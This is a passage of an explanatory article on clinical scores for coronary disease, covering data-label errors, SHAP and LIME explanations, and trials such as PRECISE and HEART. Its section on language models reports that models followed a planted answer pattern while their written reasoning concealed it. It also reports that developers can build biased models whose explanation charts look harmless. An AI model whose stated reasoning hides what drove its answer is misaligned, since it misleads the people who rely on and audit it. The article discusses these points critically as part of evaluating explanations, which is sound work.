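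Correcting the labels on the chest-pain codes turns a false statement into a true one. In the pneumonia data every label was already correct, so a user could find the problem only by asking how doctors had treated the patients. The Cleveland data probably also contain a problem that correct labels don't fix. The rate of CAD among pain-free patients remains surprisingly high after the labels are corrected, probably because of how patients were referred.

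### Four checks

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) provides a 32-item checklist for research based on machine learning. Its items include the source of the data, the definition of the outcome and the treatment of corrupt records. Completing the checklist would have exposed some of the faults above, but an author could have cited the UCI documentation in good faith and completed every item without noticing the reversed codes. The following checks involve looking at the data themselves, which takes an afternoon for a file as small as Cleveland's.

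1. Trace the file back to its first publication and compare the numbers. A Cleveland file should have 303 patients, and 139 of them should have CAD. If it has 165 cases, the outcome is reversed. Compare the individual categories too, and look for earlier papers on the same patients. The study that settled the pain codes came out three years before the one that most users of the data cite.

2. Before fitting a model, ask a clinician which way each variable should push the risk, and write down the answers. Then calculate the share of patients with the disease in each category. If a result contradicts the clinician, check the coding first. If the coding is right, keep the result and find out how doctors selected and treated those patients. This check can miss two errors that cancel out, so it does not replace the first.

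3. Count the different patients as well as the rows, and do it before splitting the data. Compare the training file with any file meant for external validation. All copies of a patient belong on the same side of the split. Two identical rows may occasionally be two people, so it is worth running the analysis with and without the extra row, as Mohiuddin and colleagues did for the one identical pair in their file. It made almost no difference.

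4. For every variable, establish whether the doctor would know it at the moment of using the score. The longer UCI files include ten variables that describe the arteries on the angiogram, and a model that used them would simply be reading the diagnosis. Another variable, the number of vessels "colored" by fluoroscopy, sounds as though it came from the angiogram too, but it records calcium seen on a separate X-ray and is a fair predictor. Mistakes of this kind can be very large. In *Temporal validation and data leakage auditing in hospital readmission prediction* (2026), adding information recorded after patients had left hospital raised the AUC of every model by 0.31 to 0.36, to above 0.91. Without it, the best model had an AUC of 0.63.

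## Checking that an explanation matches the model

Even when the data are right, an explanation can misdescribe how the model used them. The Cleveland formula of 1986 is a good test case because it has only three weights and anyone can compare an explanation with it. SHAP and LIME are two of the most widely used post hoc explanation methods.

### What SHAP computes

SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and divides the gap between that average and one patient's prediction among the inputs. It treats every input as unknown at first, then reveals the patient's values one at a time and records how much each changes the prediction. The order can matter, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

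SHAP value of input j = average over all orders of [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of inputs revealed before j, and v(S) is the model's prediction from those inputs alone. Software usually fills in each unknown input with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. Three inputs have six possible orders, but 13 have more than six billion, so programs sample the orders or use shortcuts designed for one kind of model.

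For an additive formula such as logistic regression in log odds, there is no need to try the orders. An unknown input contributes its weight times the average value, bⱼ × mⱼ. Revealing it replaces this with bⱼ × xⱼ, whatever else the model already knows. The change is the same in every order, so:

SHAP value of input j = bⱼ × (xⱼ − mⱼ)

The 55-year-old man with typical angina has log odds of 1.31, a probability of 79%. The average Cleveland patient was 54.4 years old and had a pain score of 1.84. About 68% were men, coded −1, which makes the average sex code −0.36. His SHAP values are:

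Age: 0.07 × (55 − 54.4) = +0.04

Sex: −0.85 × (−1 + 0.36) = +0.54

Pain: −1.10 × (1 − 1.84) = +0.92

These add up to 1.50, so the starting point is 1.31 − 1.50 = −0.19, a probability of 45%.

His age contributes very little because he is about as old as the average Cleveland patient, although ten more years would double his odds. If he were compared with a 40-year-old woman with no pain, his age would contribute 1.05, his sex 1.70 and his pain 3.30. A SHAP value therefore depends on the comparison group as well as the patient, and doctors had already sent everyone in the Cleveland group for an angiogram.

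Many charts show SHAP values as probabilities, and on that scale the order in which features are revealed matters even for this formula. Revealing that the patient is a man adds 13 percentage points if it comes first, but 11 if it comes after his typical angina. Averaged over all six orders, the contributions relative to the average patient are 21 points for pain, 12 for sex and 1 for age.

### What LIME computes

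LIME creates thousands of variations of the patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to the patient. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

On the log odds of the Cleveland formula, LIME would recover the original weights. To compare inputs with different units, it can multiply each weight by the input's standard deviation, which measures how much the input varies among patients. For age in the Cleveland file this is about nine years. Here are both methods for a 65-year-old man with atypical angina:

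| Input | Size of LIME weight | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 1.05 | −0.18 |
| Sex | 0.79 | +0.54 |
| Age | 0.63 | +0.74 |

The two rankings are exactly reversed, but neither is wrong. LIME measures how steeply the prediction changes with each feature near this patient, while SHAP measures how far each of his values moved the prediction from the average.

The same thing happens with models that nobody can read. Padmanabhan and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to their random forest's prediction for one low-risk patient. SHAP ranked the type of chest pain first (−0.15), followed by the slope of the exercise ECG (+0.14). LIME ranked the slope first (+0.19), then the absence of angina during exercise (−0.13), and gave chest pain only −0.02. A doctor would think the type of pain was the main reason for the low risk after seeing the SHAP chart, but that it hardly counted after seeing the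 LIME chart.

### Inputs that overlap or interact

Suppose two tests always agree, half of all patients are positive on both, and a model gives the first test a weight of 1.0 and ignores the second. For a patient with two positive results, there are two reasonable ways to calculate SHAP values.

In an example where two tests always agree and the model uses only the first, software that fills in unknown inputs at random assigns 0.5 to the first test and 0 to the second. This describes the model correctly, but the calculation relies on imaginary patients with one positive and one negative result. The software can instead fill in unknown inputs from patients who match on the known ones. Each test then gets 0.25 because the second result reveals the first, although the model never uses the second.

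Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, cites earlier work that describes this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. Being true to the model is better for checking it. However, Patel also cites a demonstration that a developer can build a biased model that behaves well on the imaginary patients, so that its SHAP and LIME charts look harmless.

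When findings interact, a SHAP value can differ from the effect of removing a finding. If two findings together add 1.0 to the log odds and neither adds anything alone, SHAP by convention splits the effect equally, giving each 0.5 when the comparison patient has neither. Removing either finding, however, would remove the whole 1.0.

*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) shows that the convention for splitting an interaction between features can even decide the sign of a feature's contribution. It compares a healthy Cleveland patient with a diseased one who had higher cholesterol, a lower maximum heart rate and a deeper dip in the exercise ECG. Splitting the interaction equally gives cholesterol a contribution of +0.0034 towards disease. The paper's own method, which accounts for the path from one patient's values to the other's, gives −0.0044. The paper warns that the wrong sign could misdirect treatment.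 That seems exaggerated here, since the whole interaction is about 0.01 of the model's output, but a larger interaction could have the same problem.

### How often the methods disagree

Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, measured the disagreement on four public health datasets. They explained a random forest's predictions with both methods and compared the order of the top five inputs, using a score where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also checked how often LIME's simple formula matched the forest's yes-or-no decision.

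| Dataset | Agreement between SHAP and LIME | LIME matches the forest's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Early diabetes | 0.66 | 92% |
| Caesarean section | 0.46 | 93% |
| Breast cancer | 0.16 | 98% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.08 | 54% |

For breast cancer, LIME's predictions nearly always matched the random forest's, but its explanations had little in common with SHAP's. For diabetic eye disease, its predictions matched the forest's barely more than half the time.

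In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, the two methods shared between one and four of their top five inputs, depending on the model and the stage of disease. The average overlap was lowest for logistic regression (2.5) and highest for a random forest (4.0). So the methods can disagree even when the model is readable, as the Cleveland formula also showed.

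Some studies do find agreement. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, both methods ranked the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat first, then diabetes, then age. Their agreement is good evidence about the one model they both examined, but an equally accurate model might rank the inputs differently. The paper therefore goes too far in calling these "indisputably the core predictors".

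### Four tests

An explanation should pass at least four tests: fidelity, completeness, stability and correct direction.

Fidelity means that the explanation predicts what the model does. LIME's 54% is a clear failure. Patel found that LIME's linear formula typically accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the model's predictions around a person. SHAP's shares must add up exactly to each prediction, but that doesn't show that the individual shares are right, since crediting all 1.50 of the Cleveland man's log odds to his pain would add up just as well. A better check is to change one input and run the model again. Setting his pain score to the average of 1.84 should lower his log odds by 0.92, and it does.

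A complete explanation leaves out nothing important. A chart of the top five inputs may omit several small effects that together outweigh the top input. LIME's shares don't add up to the prediction, so a reader cannot tell how much is missing. The Anchors method gives an if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction, but the rule may cover few patients. When Qureshi and colleagues required 99% precision, the average rule applied to about 19% of people in the early diabetes data and 1% in the eye disease data.

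An explanation is stable if small, irrelevant changes leave it much the same. The simplest test is to run the method again. LIME draws its variations at random, and in Patel's experiment two runs on the same person ranked the inputs slightly differently. The typical correlation between runs was 0.94, compared with 0.997 for SHAP.

Rounding an input can matter more. Patel grouped age into bands, without changing the model, and explained its predictions for 120 people in American census data. The predicted class changed for at most 6% of people. For 45–94%, depending on the bands, the class stayed the same but the SHAP value for age changed by more than it varied between repeated runs. The three most important inputs usually stayed the same, so a reader who looked only at those would usually miss the change.

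Age bands like those in the RF-CL table can even change the sign of a SHAP value. In the Cleveland formula, treating a man of 53 as 55 would change his SHAP value for age from −0.10 to +0.04, so his age would slightly raise his estimated risk instead of slightly lowering it.

Refitting the model on different patients is a harder test. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, drew 200 random resamples from 4,434 people in the Framingham study. They trained a small neural network on each resample, using age, sex, cholesterol, body mass index and two blood pressure readings as inputs. In one network the two blood pressure readings were the most important inputs, and in some others they ranked at the bottom. These inputs carry overlapping information, so a network can rely on one or another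 with little loss of accuracy.

The predictions also varied. A normally trained network differed from the middle of the 200 predictions by 8.8 percentage points on average. Matijevic and Yau reduced this to 5.7 points by penalising the network during training for differing from the resampled predictions, with no real change in the AUC. Averaging all 200 networks gave even steadier predictions, but left 200 different explanations.

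The Cleveland file has about a fifteenth as many patients. Only seven of its pain-free patients had CAD, and a random resample of 303 would typically draw these patients between three and 11 times in total. The weight for "no pain", and any SHAP value based on it, could therefore change considerably between refits.

The make-up of the training data also affects explanations. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* describes models that identify lung cancer from British general practice records. As the share of cancer cases in the training data fell, LIME's ten most important inputs overlapped less with those from a balanced dataset.

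An explanation has the correct direction if it has the right sign and attaches that sign to the right finding. A chart by Padmanabhan and colleagues matches their model but fails this test. It shows the highest risk for chest pain type 4, which their table labels "asymptomatic", the reversed label from the UCI documentation. They describe the model's patterns as broadly consistent with cardiology. Rerunning the model cannot reveal a wrong label, so this test needs someone with clinical knowledge.

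### Whether an explanation can justify one decision

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that, when doctors decide about a single patient, current methods are unlikely to fulfill people's hopes that explanations will earn clinicians' trust, reveal how the system reached its answer and reduce bias. They think thorough validation serves those aims more directly, and they advise against making explanations a condition of use.

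In Budapest, the Detrano algorithm's probabilities were ten percentage points too high on average. A SHAP chart for any one of those patients would have shown age, sex and chest pain affecting the prediction in the expected directions, but it would not have revealed the error. Only a comparison with the angiograms did. A plausible explanation may even make a wrong probability more convincing.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about regulation. It cautions against requiring explanations for black-box devices, which for now would mean adding post hoc methods to them. Rudin starts from the same weakness in post hoc methods but concludes that developers should build interpretable models instead.

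Validation measures performance over a group, so it can miss errors in individual predictions. Validation on the stored codes would not have caught the reversed menu in the web form. But a SHAP chart for the man whom the form gave a 12% probability would have shown typical angina lowering his log odds by 2.4, which a cardiologist should find absurd. An explanation can help reveal such errors, provided the reader checks the data when a result looks strange instead of explaining it away.

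Those who defend explanations mostly have this kind of checking in mind. Padmanabhan and colleagues consider explanations key to auditing models and suggest looking more closely wherever two methods disagree. An opponent quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) concedes that technical explanations may help manufacturers and auditors, but says they offer little to a doctor without the technical background. This division makes sense because an auditor can follow up a suspicious chart with tests on thousands of patients, so a misleading chart wastes only time, while a doctor has one patient and a few minutes. Auditors should still be wary when the developer has a reason to hide something, because a dishonest developer can design the model to produce misleading explanations.

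The same review quotes a defence of simplified explanations that compares them to the ideal gas law, which leaves out much about real gases but still helps people understand them. The analogy holds only in part, because physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, such as at very high pressure, while a doctor reading a LIME chart usually doesn't know whether the method fails for that patient.

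### Explanations with a logical guarantee

For a small enough model, a computer can prove that an explanation is correct. Bezerra, Viana and colleagues did this for the Framingham points score in *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI* (2026). They translated the score's tables into logical rules and gave them to a program that checks whether one set of statements implies another.

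The program looks for a sufficient reason, a set of facts about the patient that determines the risk category regardless of the other facts. It starts with all the facts and removes them one at a time. If the remaining facts still guarantee the same category, the program leaves the removed fact out. Otherwise, it puts the fact back.

One example is a 70-year-old man who doesn't smoke and has diabetes, an untreated systolic blood pressure of 170, total cholesterol of 283 and HDL cholesterol of 30. He scores 26 points, and a man with 15 or more is in the high-risk category. The program's sufficient reason is his age, diabetes and blood pressure. It leaves out total cholesterol, although that gives him four points and diabetes and blood pressure give him only three each.

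The facts in this reason do guarantee the result, but they are not the only set that does. For a man, an age of 70 gives 14 points and a blood pressure of 170 gives at least three. The lowest possible values for everything else subtract two, which leaves 15, still high risk. So "a man of 70 with a blood pressure of 170" is also a sufficient reason, and it does not include diabetes. Which reason the program prints depends on the order in which it tries to remove the facts. A patient who reads that diabetes is one of the reasons for the result could easily think, wrongly, that the category would change without it.

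Bezerra and colleagues ran the program on all 22,000 possible combinations of inputs. More than three quarters of the sufficient reasons contained at least five of the score's eight inputs, and an explanation that long mostly repeats the patient's record. This figure counts rare combinations as much as common ones, so it doesn't measure how often actual patients would get explanations this long.

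The program also produces counterfactual explanations, which list the inputs a patient could change to reach a lower category. For 47% of the combinations at moderate or high risk, changing one input was enough. Systolic blood pressure appeared in 44% of these explanations, total cholesterol in 42%, and treatment for blood pressure in 31%. The last figure is alarming because the score gives a treated man two more points than an untreated man with the same blood pressure, so the only change in treatment that lowers his score is to stop taking the tablets.

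### A test of whether a model is explainable

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a way to test whether a model is explainable. Someone divides the model into parts and writes a note on each, stating plainly what the part does and giving evidence that the statement is true. Further notes explain how the parts combine. The model passes if the notes cover every part and combination and the intended readers accept the evidence.

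The second requirement can rule out a model even when each of its parts is easy to explain. In a regression with 10,000 inputs, each weight is easy to explain, but knowing that all 10,000 add up doesn't help anyone understand the model as a whole. An ordinary neural network usually fails before reaching this requirement because it has no obvious parts. Even a tiny one with four inputs and two layers of 16 units has 336 connections, which can form more than 10¹⁰¹ different groups. Merry and colleagues present the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it might still be explainable.

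They applied it to PREDICT, which about a third of general practices in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. Its developers fitted it to 401,752 patients. It has 12 inputs and three interactions, with separate formulas for women and men:

risk = 1 − S^(e^η)

S is the share of people at the reference values who stay free of disease for five years, and η is the weighted sum of the patient's differences from those values. For men, S is 0.9748, so the risk at the reference values is 2.5%. Current smoking multiplies a man's rate of disease by 1.66, which raises the risk to 1 − 0.9748^1.66, or 4.1%.

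The explanation has 12 notes on inputs, four on groups of inputs and one on the whole. One note mistakenly gives former smokers a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, while the evidence beneath it gives 9% for women and 8% for men. Merry and colleagues drafted the notes with AI tools and then checked them by hand, but missed this error. By their own standard, the published explanation fails until someone corrects the note. The error was still easy to find because the claim and the number were next to each other, whereas a SHAP chart has no written claims that a reader could check this way.

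A perfect set of notes would show only that people understand the model, and Merry and colleagues acknowledge that a fully explained model can still be wrong about the world.

### "Lower this value and your risk falls"

PREDICT also gives a higher risk to people who take blood pressure tablets, by 40% for women and 34% for men with average blood pressure. According to the note on this input, this is because doctors prescribe the tablets to people who are already at higher risk. A SHAP chart would correctly show "blood pressure tablets" raising the model's predicted risk, but a patient could easily conclude that stopping the tablets would help.

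A counterfactual for the Framingham score changes one entry on the form and assumes that everything else stays the same, so it can wrongly suggest that stopping treatment would lower a patient's risk. For example, a 62-year-old man who neither smokes nor has diabetes, with a treated systolic blood pressure of 135, total cholesterol of 180 and HDL cholesterol of 47, has 15 points and a ten-year risk of 21.6%. Changing "treated" to "untreated" gives him 13 points and a risk of 15.6%, which moves him from high to moderate risk. But if he stopped taking his tablets and his blood pressure rose to 160, he would have 15 points again.

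"Lower this value and your risk falls" is a claim about cause and effect, but a risk score describes how the disease varies between people with different values. A person who changes a value does not become like the people who always had it. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* also notes that the share of a model's output attributed to an input does not by itself identify a cause or an effective treatment.

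Diagnostic models support such claims even less than prognostic ones, because many of their inputs are effects of the disease. Suppose the 55-year-old man took a drug that completely stopped his angina. If his doctor then entered "no pain" in the Cleveland formula, his estimated probability of CAD would fall from 79% to 12%, but his arteries would be just as narrow. Cholesterol does help to cause the disease, but lowering it today does not reopen an artery that has narrowed over decades.

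To tell a patient what a treatment would do, a doctor needs evidence from randomized trials. The doctor can then use a well-calibrated prognostic score to estimate the patient's starting risk and apply the effect found in the trials to it.

### A language model's written reasoning

A language model can give a diagnosis and write out its reasons, but those reasons may not describe the computation that produced the diagnosis. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this with general reasoning questions, arranging the examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning supported the choice without mentioning the pattern. A similar test could be run with heart patients. Pattabhi showed that swapping the chest pain label changed the models' answers, but measured only the probability of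 "Yes". A researcher could also ask for reasons, swap the label for the same patient, and check whether the reasons mention chest pain whenever the swap changes the diagnosis. If they mention only age and sex, they do not reflect how the model reached its answer. A doctor can still check each fact in the written argument against the patient's record and each step against medical knowledge, but this does not show whether the model relied on that argument.

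## Testing scores and explanations with clinicians

A score helps a patient only if it leads a doctor to make a better decision. Neither the 1989 tests of the Detrano algorithm nor the 1982 comparison with cardiologists examined how doctors would use the score. Researchers have four main ways to study this, each closer to real care than the one before.

### From written cases to randomized trials

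In a vignette experiment, clinicians diagnose written cases, some with a computer's advice and some without. Everyone judges similar cases, and the researchers can give wrong advice on purpose, which would be unethical with real patients. But a written case leaves out much of what a doctor would notice. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* lists omissions such as skin changes, unusual responses and visible signs of distress, and adds that some participants hurry through the questionnaire. Wrong answers also harm nobody, so participants may take more risks or think less carefully than they would on a ward.

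In silent running, the program calculates a score for every real patient who arrives, but the doctors don't see it. Researchers later compare the scores with the diagnoses to check whether the probabilities fit current patients, and they also check whether the inputs are available in time. If doctors' own menu choices had fed the program, silent running could have caught the reversed chest-pain menu in the web form, because men given a 12% probability would have repeatedly turned out to have CAD. Silent running cannot show how doctors respond to a score.

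In early live use, researchers observe whether a few doctors open the program, enter the findings correctly, understand the score and follow it. If patients then spend less time in hospital, the score may be the reason, but a new blood test or a quieter season could also explain the change.

A randomized trial lets chance decide which patients get the score. A doctor who has learned a score can't forget it when treating the next patient, so researchers sometimes randomize whole hospitals instead. Most trials are too small to measure rare harms, and many test a score together with other changes.

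The HEART Pathway, a procedure for emergency patients with chest pain, went through most of these stages. *HEART Pathway Accelerated Diagnostic Protocol Implementation* reports that its developers first tested it on existing records. Among 1,070 patients whom doctors had already judged to be at low risk, the Pathway flagged all 12 who had a serious cardiac event within 30 days and would have let 82% go home early. Among 991 sicker patients from 18 American emergency departments, it flagged 218 of the 220 with a heart attack or a similar emergency, but would have let only 20% go home early. Both percentages depend on doctors following its advice. The developers then ran a randomized trial before introducing the Pathway into routine care.

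### The biased model of 2023

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known vignette experiment on explanations, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read up to nine cases of sudden breathing failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. Two cases came without computer advice, to measure baseline accuracy. Six came with a model's predictions, and the researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw explanations, which were images highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. The researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of these six cases.

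Adding the changes they report to the baseline gives these accuracies:

| Advice | Prediction only (231 clinicians) | Prediction and explanation (226 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73% | 73% |
| Standard model | 76% | 77% |
| Biased model | 62% | 64% |

The standard model improved clinicians' accuracy slightly, and most of that gain came from its predictions rather than its explanations. The biased model lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding explanations reduced that loss by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so they may have had no effect.

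*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan summary of the study, gives the example of a model whose explanation showed that it used low bone density in patients over 80, which has no bearing on why someone can't breathe. A clinician who understood the image should have discarded the prediction. Perhaps few understood it, since a highlighted patch shows which area a model used but not how that area affected the prediction.

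The models date from 2022, and today's programs make different mistakes. But the experiment was mainly about people, and there is little reason to think clinicians have become much better at reading highlighted X-rays since then.

### When explanations help

Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. An explanation should reduce both, but it can instead just make the advice more persuasive, and average accuracy alone may not reveal the difference.

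Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor's first opinion differs from the program's in 30 of 100 cases, and that the program is right in 20 of them and the doctor in 10. A doctor who defers to the program half the time, regardless of who is right, corrects 10 errors and makes 5 new ones, a net gain of 5. If an explanation raises that rate to 80%, still regardless of who is right, the doctor corrects 16 errors and makes 8 new ones, a net gain of 8. Accuracy has improved, although the doctor is no better at telling good advice from bad. If the program had been right in only 10 of the 30 cases, the same explanation would have turned a net loss of 5 into a net loss of 8.

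*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a 2024 experiment in which explanations helped participants assess sore throats remotely. The researchers used a mock-up of a program that always gave correct advice, so anything that made participants more likely to follow the advice would raise their accuracy. The result is encouraging because it shows that explanations can reduce under-reliance, but the study could not detect over-reliance, as the paper acknowledges.

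The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the program's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a highlighted image. The last gain was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so part of any gain could have come from practice. In another of the eight, 118 people who were not medical experts understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than LIME's.

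*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* cites a study in which 63 surgeons and other physicians rated explanations written for clinicians higher for trust and usability than raw SHAP charts. But such ratings are a poor guide to how people use a program's advice. In another study it cites, of 223 dermatologists, trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on a program. Those with very high trust tended to rely on it too much, and those with very low trust too little.

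*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a more direct check of whether clinicians use the content of explanations. In ten cases, clinicians chose an insulin dose alone, then with a program's recommended dose, and then with a scrambled explanation. The researchers had scrambled the explanations by attaching each contribution to the wrong input. Experts made sure that no scrambled explanation described a rare but real situation, and nobody told the clinicians about the scrambling. If scrambled explanations persuade clinicians as well as real ones do, the clinicians aren't using the content. Ten cases are very few, but the idea is good and other researchers could easily copy it.

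### A chatbot and a dashboard for the Cleveland data

In October 2026, *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* compared a standard dashboard of charts and sliders with a chatbot. Both gave the same explanations of the small decision tree fitted to the Cleveland records, using SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for changing a patient's values to see the effect. In the chatbot, a language model turned each question into a request for a calculation. The language model did not receive the results, so it could not misreport them or pass patients' records to an outside company.

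The researchers recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI writing or other misconduct, apparently for the 25-euro gift card. The remaining five included a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student and several master's students. Each answered six questions with each tool, in an order that varied between participants, and then rated the tool from 1 to 5.

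With either tool, all five participants could find a patient's prediction and say how it responded to a changed value. Their answers about which finding had contributed most to one patient's prediction depended on the tool. With the chatbot, four of the five gave the correct finding for that patient. With the dashboard, all five instead gave the finding that mattered most across all patients, because the two charts were side by side. When asked what kind of model made the predictions, one participant named the language model behind the chatbot instead of the decision tree.

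The typical participant rated the chatbot two points higher for ease of use, clarity and understanding, but no higher for trust or willingness to use it again. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two tools equally on everything. All three participants interviewed wanted the two combined. With only five participants, the ratings are useful for improving the design but not for much else.

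The study is also limited by its task, because nobody had to diagnose a patient or decide whether to accept a prediction, although the tree had misclassified a fifth of its test patients. It therefore shows whether people could find an explanation, but not whether the explanation helped them catch an error. All five participants picked "thal" from the dashboard. The paper describes this variable as the patient's status for thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, and one participant wrote "Thalassemia?" in the answer, but in the Cleveland records it is the result of the thallium scan. A doctor who took the paper's label at face value would wrongly conclude that a blood disorder was the main sign of narrowed arteries.

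### PRECISE: a score that decides whom to test

The work described here includes no randomized evidence of this kind for the Detrano algorithm, but a later trial, PRECISE, tested a score on the same decision. *Comparison of an Initial Risk-Based Testing Strategy vs Usual Testing* (Douglas, Nanna and colleagues, 2023) reports that the trial enrolled 2,103 patients with stable symptoms at 65 sites in North America and Europe. The patients' median pre-test probability of obstructive CAD was 16%.

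The trial used the PROMISE minimal risk score, named after the earlier trial that supplied its data. The score estimates the chance that testing will find nothing wrong, so a higher score means lower risk. In the score-guided group, patients who scored above 0.46 had no test at first unless they were already known to have deposits in their arteries. The rest of this group had CT angiography. If the scan showed a narrowing of 30–90%, a computer also estimated from the images how much the narrowing reduced blood flow. In the comparison group, doctors chose between a stress test and going straight to invasive angiography.

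| Outcome within about a year | Score-guided care (1,057) | Usual testing (1,046) |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive angiogram, any result | 135 | 177 |
| Invasive angiogram without obstructive CAD | 27 | 107 |
| Stent or bypass operation | 97 | 54 |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 13 | 5 |
| Death | 5 | 7 |

The main outcome combined deaths, heart attacks and angiograms that found no obstruction. It occurred in 4.2% of the score-guided group and 11.3% of the others. Nearly all of this large difference comes from the angiograms, which count as much as deaths in the combined outcome.

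The worrying result is the heart attack rate, which was 2.65 times as high with score-guided care. The confidence interval runs from 0.96 to 7.36, so the true ratio could be anything from no difference to a serious harm. Of the eight extra heart attacks, three occurred around a procedure and three were of a type caused by a shortage of blood supply without a new clot. Douglas and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the strategy caused the extra heart attacks, including a smaller gap among patients who received the care assigned to them. They reasonably call the comparison inconclusive and ask for more trials.

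The trial as a whole can't separate the effect of the score from that of the CT scan. However, the researchers randomized the patients with minimal risk separately, so the two groups of these patients can be compared fairly. The 422 patients had an average age of 46, and 72% were women. None of the 214 assigned to wait died or had a heart attack. Among the 208 who had usual testing, one died of a non-cardiac cause and one had a heart attack. There were 2 invasive angiograms without obstructive CAD in the group assigned to wait, compared with 12 in the usual testing group.

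Across the whole trial, score-guided care avoided 80 such angiograms, only about 10 of them in the group that the score kept out of testing. Most of the benefit therefore came from the CT strategy. Nobody who waited had a heart attack, so any harm must have come from the CT strategy too.

No events among 214 people is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4% (a common approximation is 3 divided by the number of people). There are also two reasons to be careful with the threshold. It selected the lowest-risk tenth of patients in PROMISE, but a fifth of patients in PRECISE. *Identification of patients with stable chest pain deriving minimal value* also tested the score on 1,764 Scottish patients. The score ranked them better than an older model did (AUC 0.785 against 0.730), but it overestimated their chance of having minimal risk. This is the dangerous kind of error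 for this score, because patients who need a test would miss it.

### The HEART score in emergency departments

For patients with sudden chest pain, the more urgent question is whether they are having a heart attack. The HEART score gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items: the patient's history, the ECG, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Doctors chose the points from clinical experience, not by regression. A total of 0–3 means low risk, and the recommendation is to send the patient home.

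Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain*, tested the HEART score on 3,648 patients in nine Dutch hospitals. All the hospitals began with usual care, and every six weeks another one, chosen at random, switched to the score. This design lets researchers compare each hospital before and after the switch while allowing for changes that would have happened anyway.

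Within six weeks, 18.9% of patients assessed with the score had a serious cardiac event, a category that included treated narrowings of the coronary arteries, compared with 22.2% under usual care. After adjustment for time and hospital, the rate was 1.3 points lower with the score, but the upper confidence limit allowed for a rate 2.1 points higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 3 points, so they concluded that the score was safe. Among the 715 patients with a low score, 14 (2.0%) had an event.

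The score hardly changed care. About 35% of patients left within four hours, compared with 31% before, and the adjusted difference was less than one percentage point. Average costs fell by €197 per patient, with a confidence interval from €876 less to €450 more. The share of patients with an outpatient visit rose from 60% to 70% after the hospitals adopted the score. A simple before-and-after study would have attributed that rise to the score, but after adjustment for time and hospital, the share was about one percentage point lower with the score.

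*Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* describes the HEART Pathway, a modified version of the HEART score. It replaces the doctor's impression of the history with a fixed list of questions, adds a second troponin test after three hours, and excludes from the low-risk group anyone with known CAD, a worrying ECG or raised troponin. The exclusions correct a flaw in the original score. Under that score, a 44-year-old with one risk factor, an unremarkable history, a normal ECG and a troponin level three times the normal limit gets 3 points, which counts as low risk even though the blood test suggests a heart attack.

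In a trial of 282 patients at one hospital in North Carolina, 40% of the Pathway group went home early without further heart tests, compared with 18% under usual care. Fewer had a stress test or angiogram within 30 days (57% against 69%), and the median stay was 10 hours, against 22. None of the 66 low-risk patients had a serious cardiac event, though with so few people the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The *Henry Ford HEART Score Randomized Trial* (2017) tested early discharge in only 105 patients with low scores.

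The hospital group then built the Pathway into its electronic records and compared 3,713 patients from the year before with 4,761 from the year after. Crawford, in *Safety and Efficacy of HEART Score Use in the ED*, summarises the result as fewer hospital admissions and a very low risk of death or heart attack among low-risk patients sent home. This agrees with the trial, but the Dutch outpatient figures are a reason for caution about before-and-after comparisons.

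The American and Dutch results probably differ partly because usual care differed. In the Dutch hospitals, two thirds of patients already went home without being admitted, so using the score could change less.

### Why a correct score may change nothing

A score affects a patient's care only if its advice differs from what the doctor would have done and the doctor then follows it. In the Dutch trial, 39% of patients had a low score, and doctors followed the advice for 59% of them. That is about 23% of all patients, and many of those patients would have gone home anyway.

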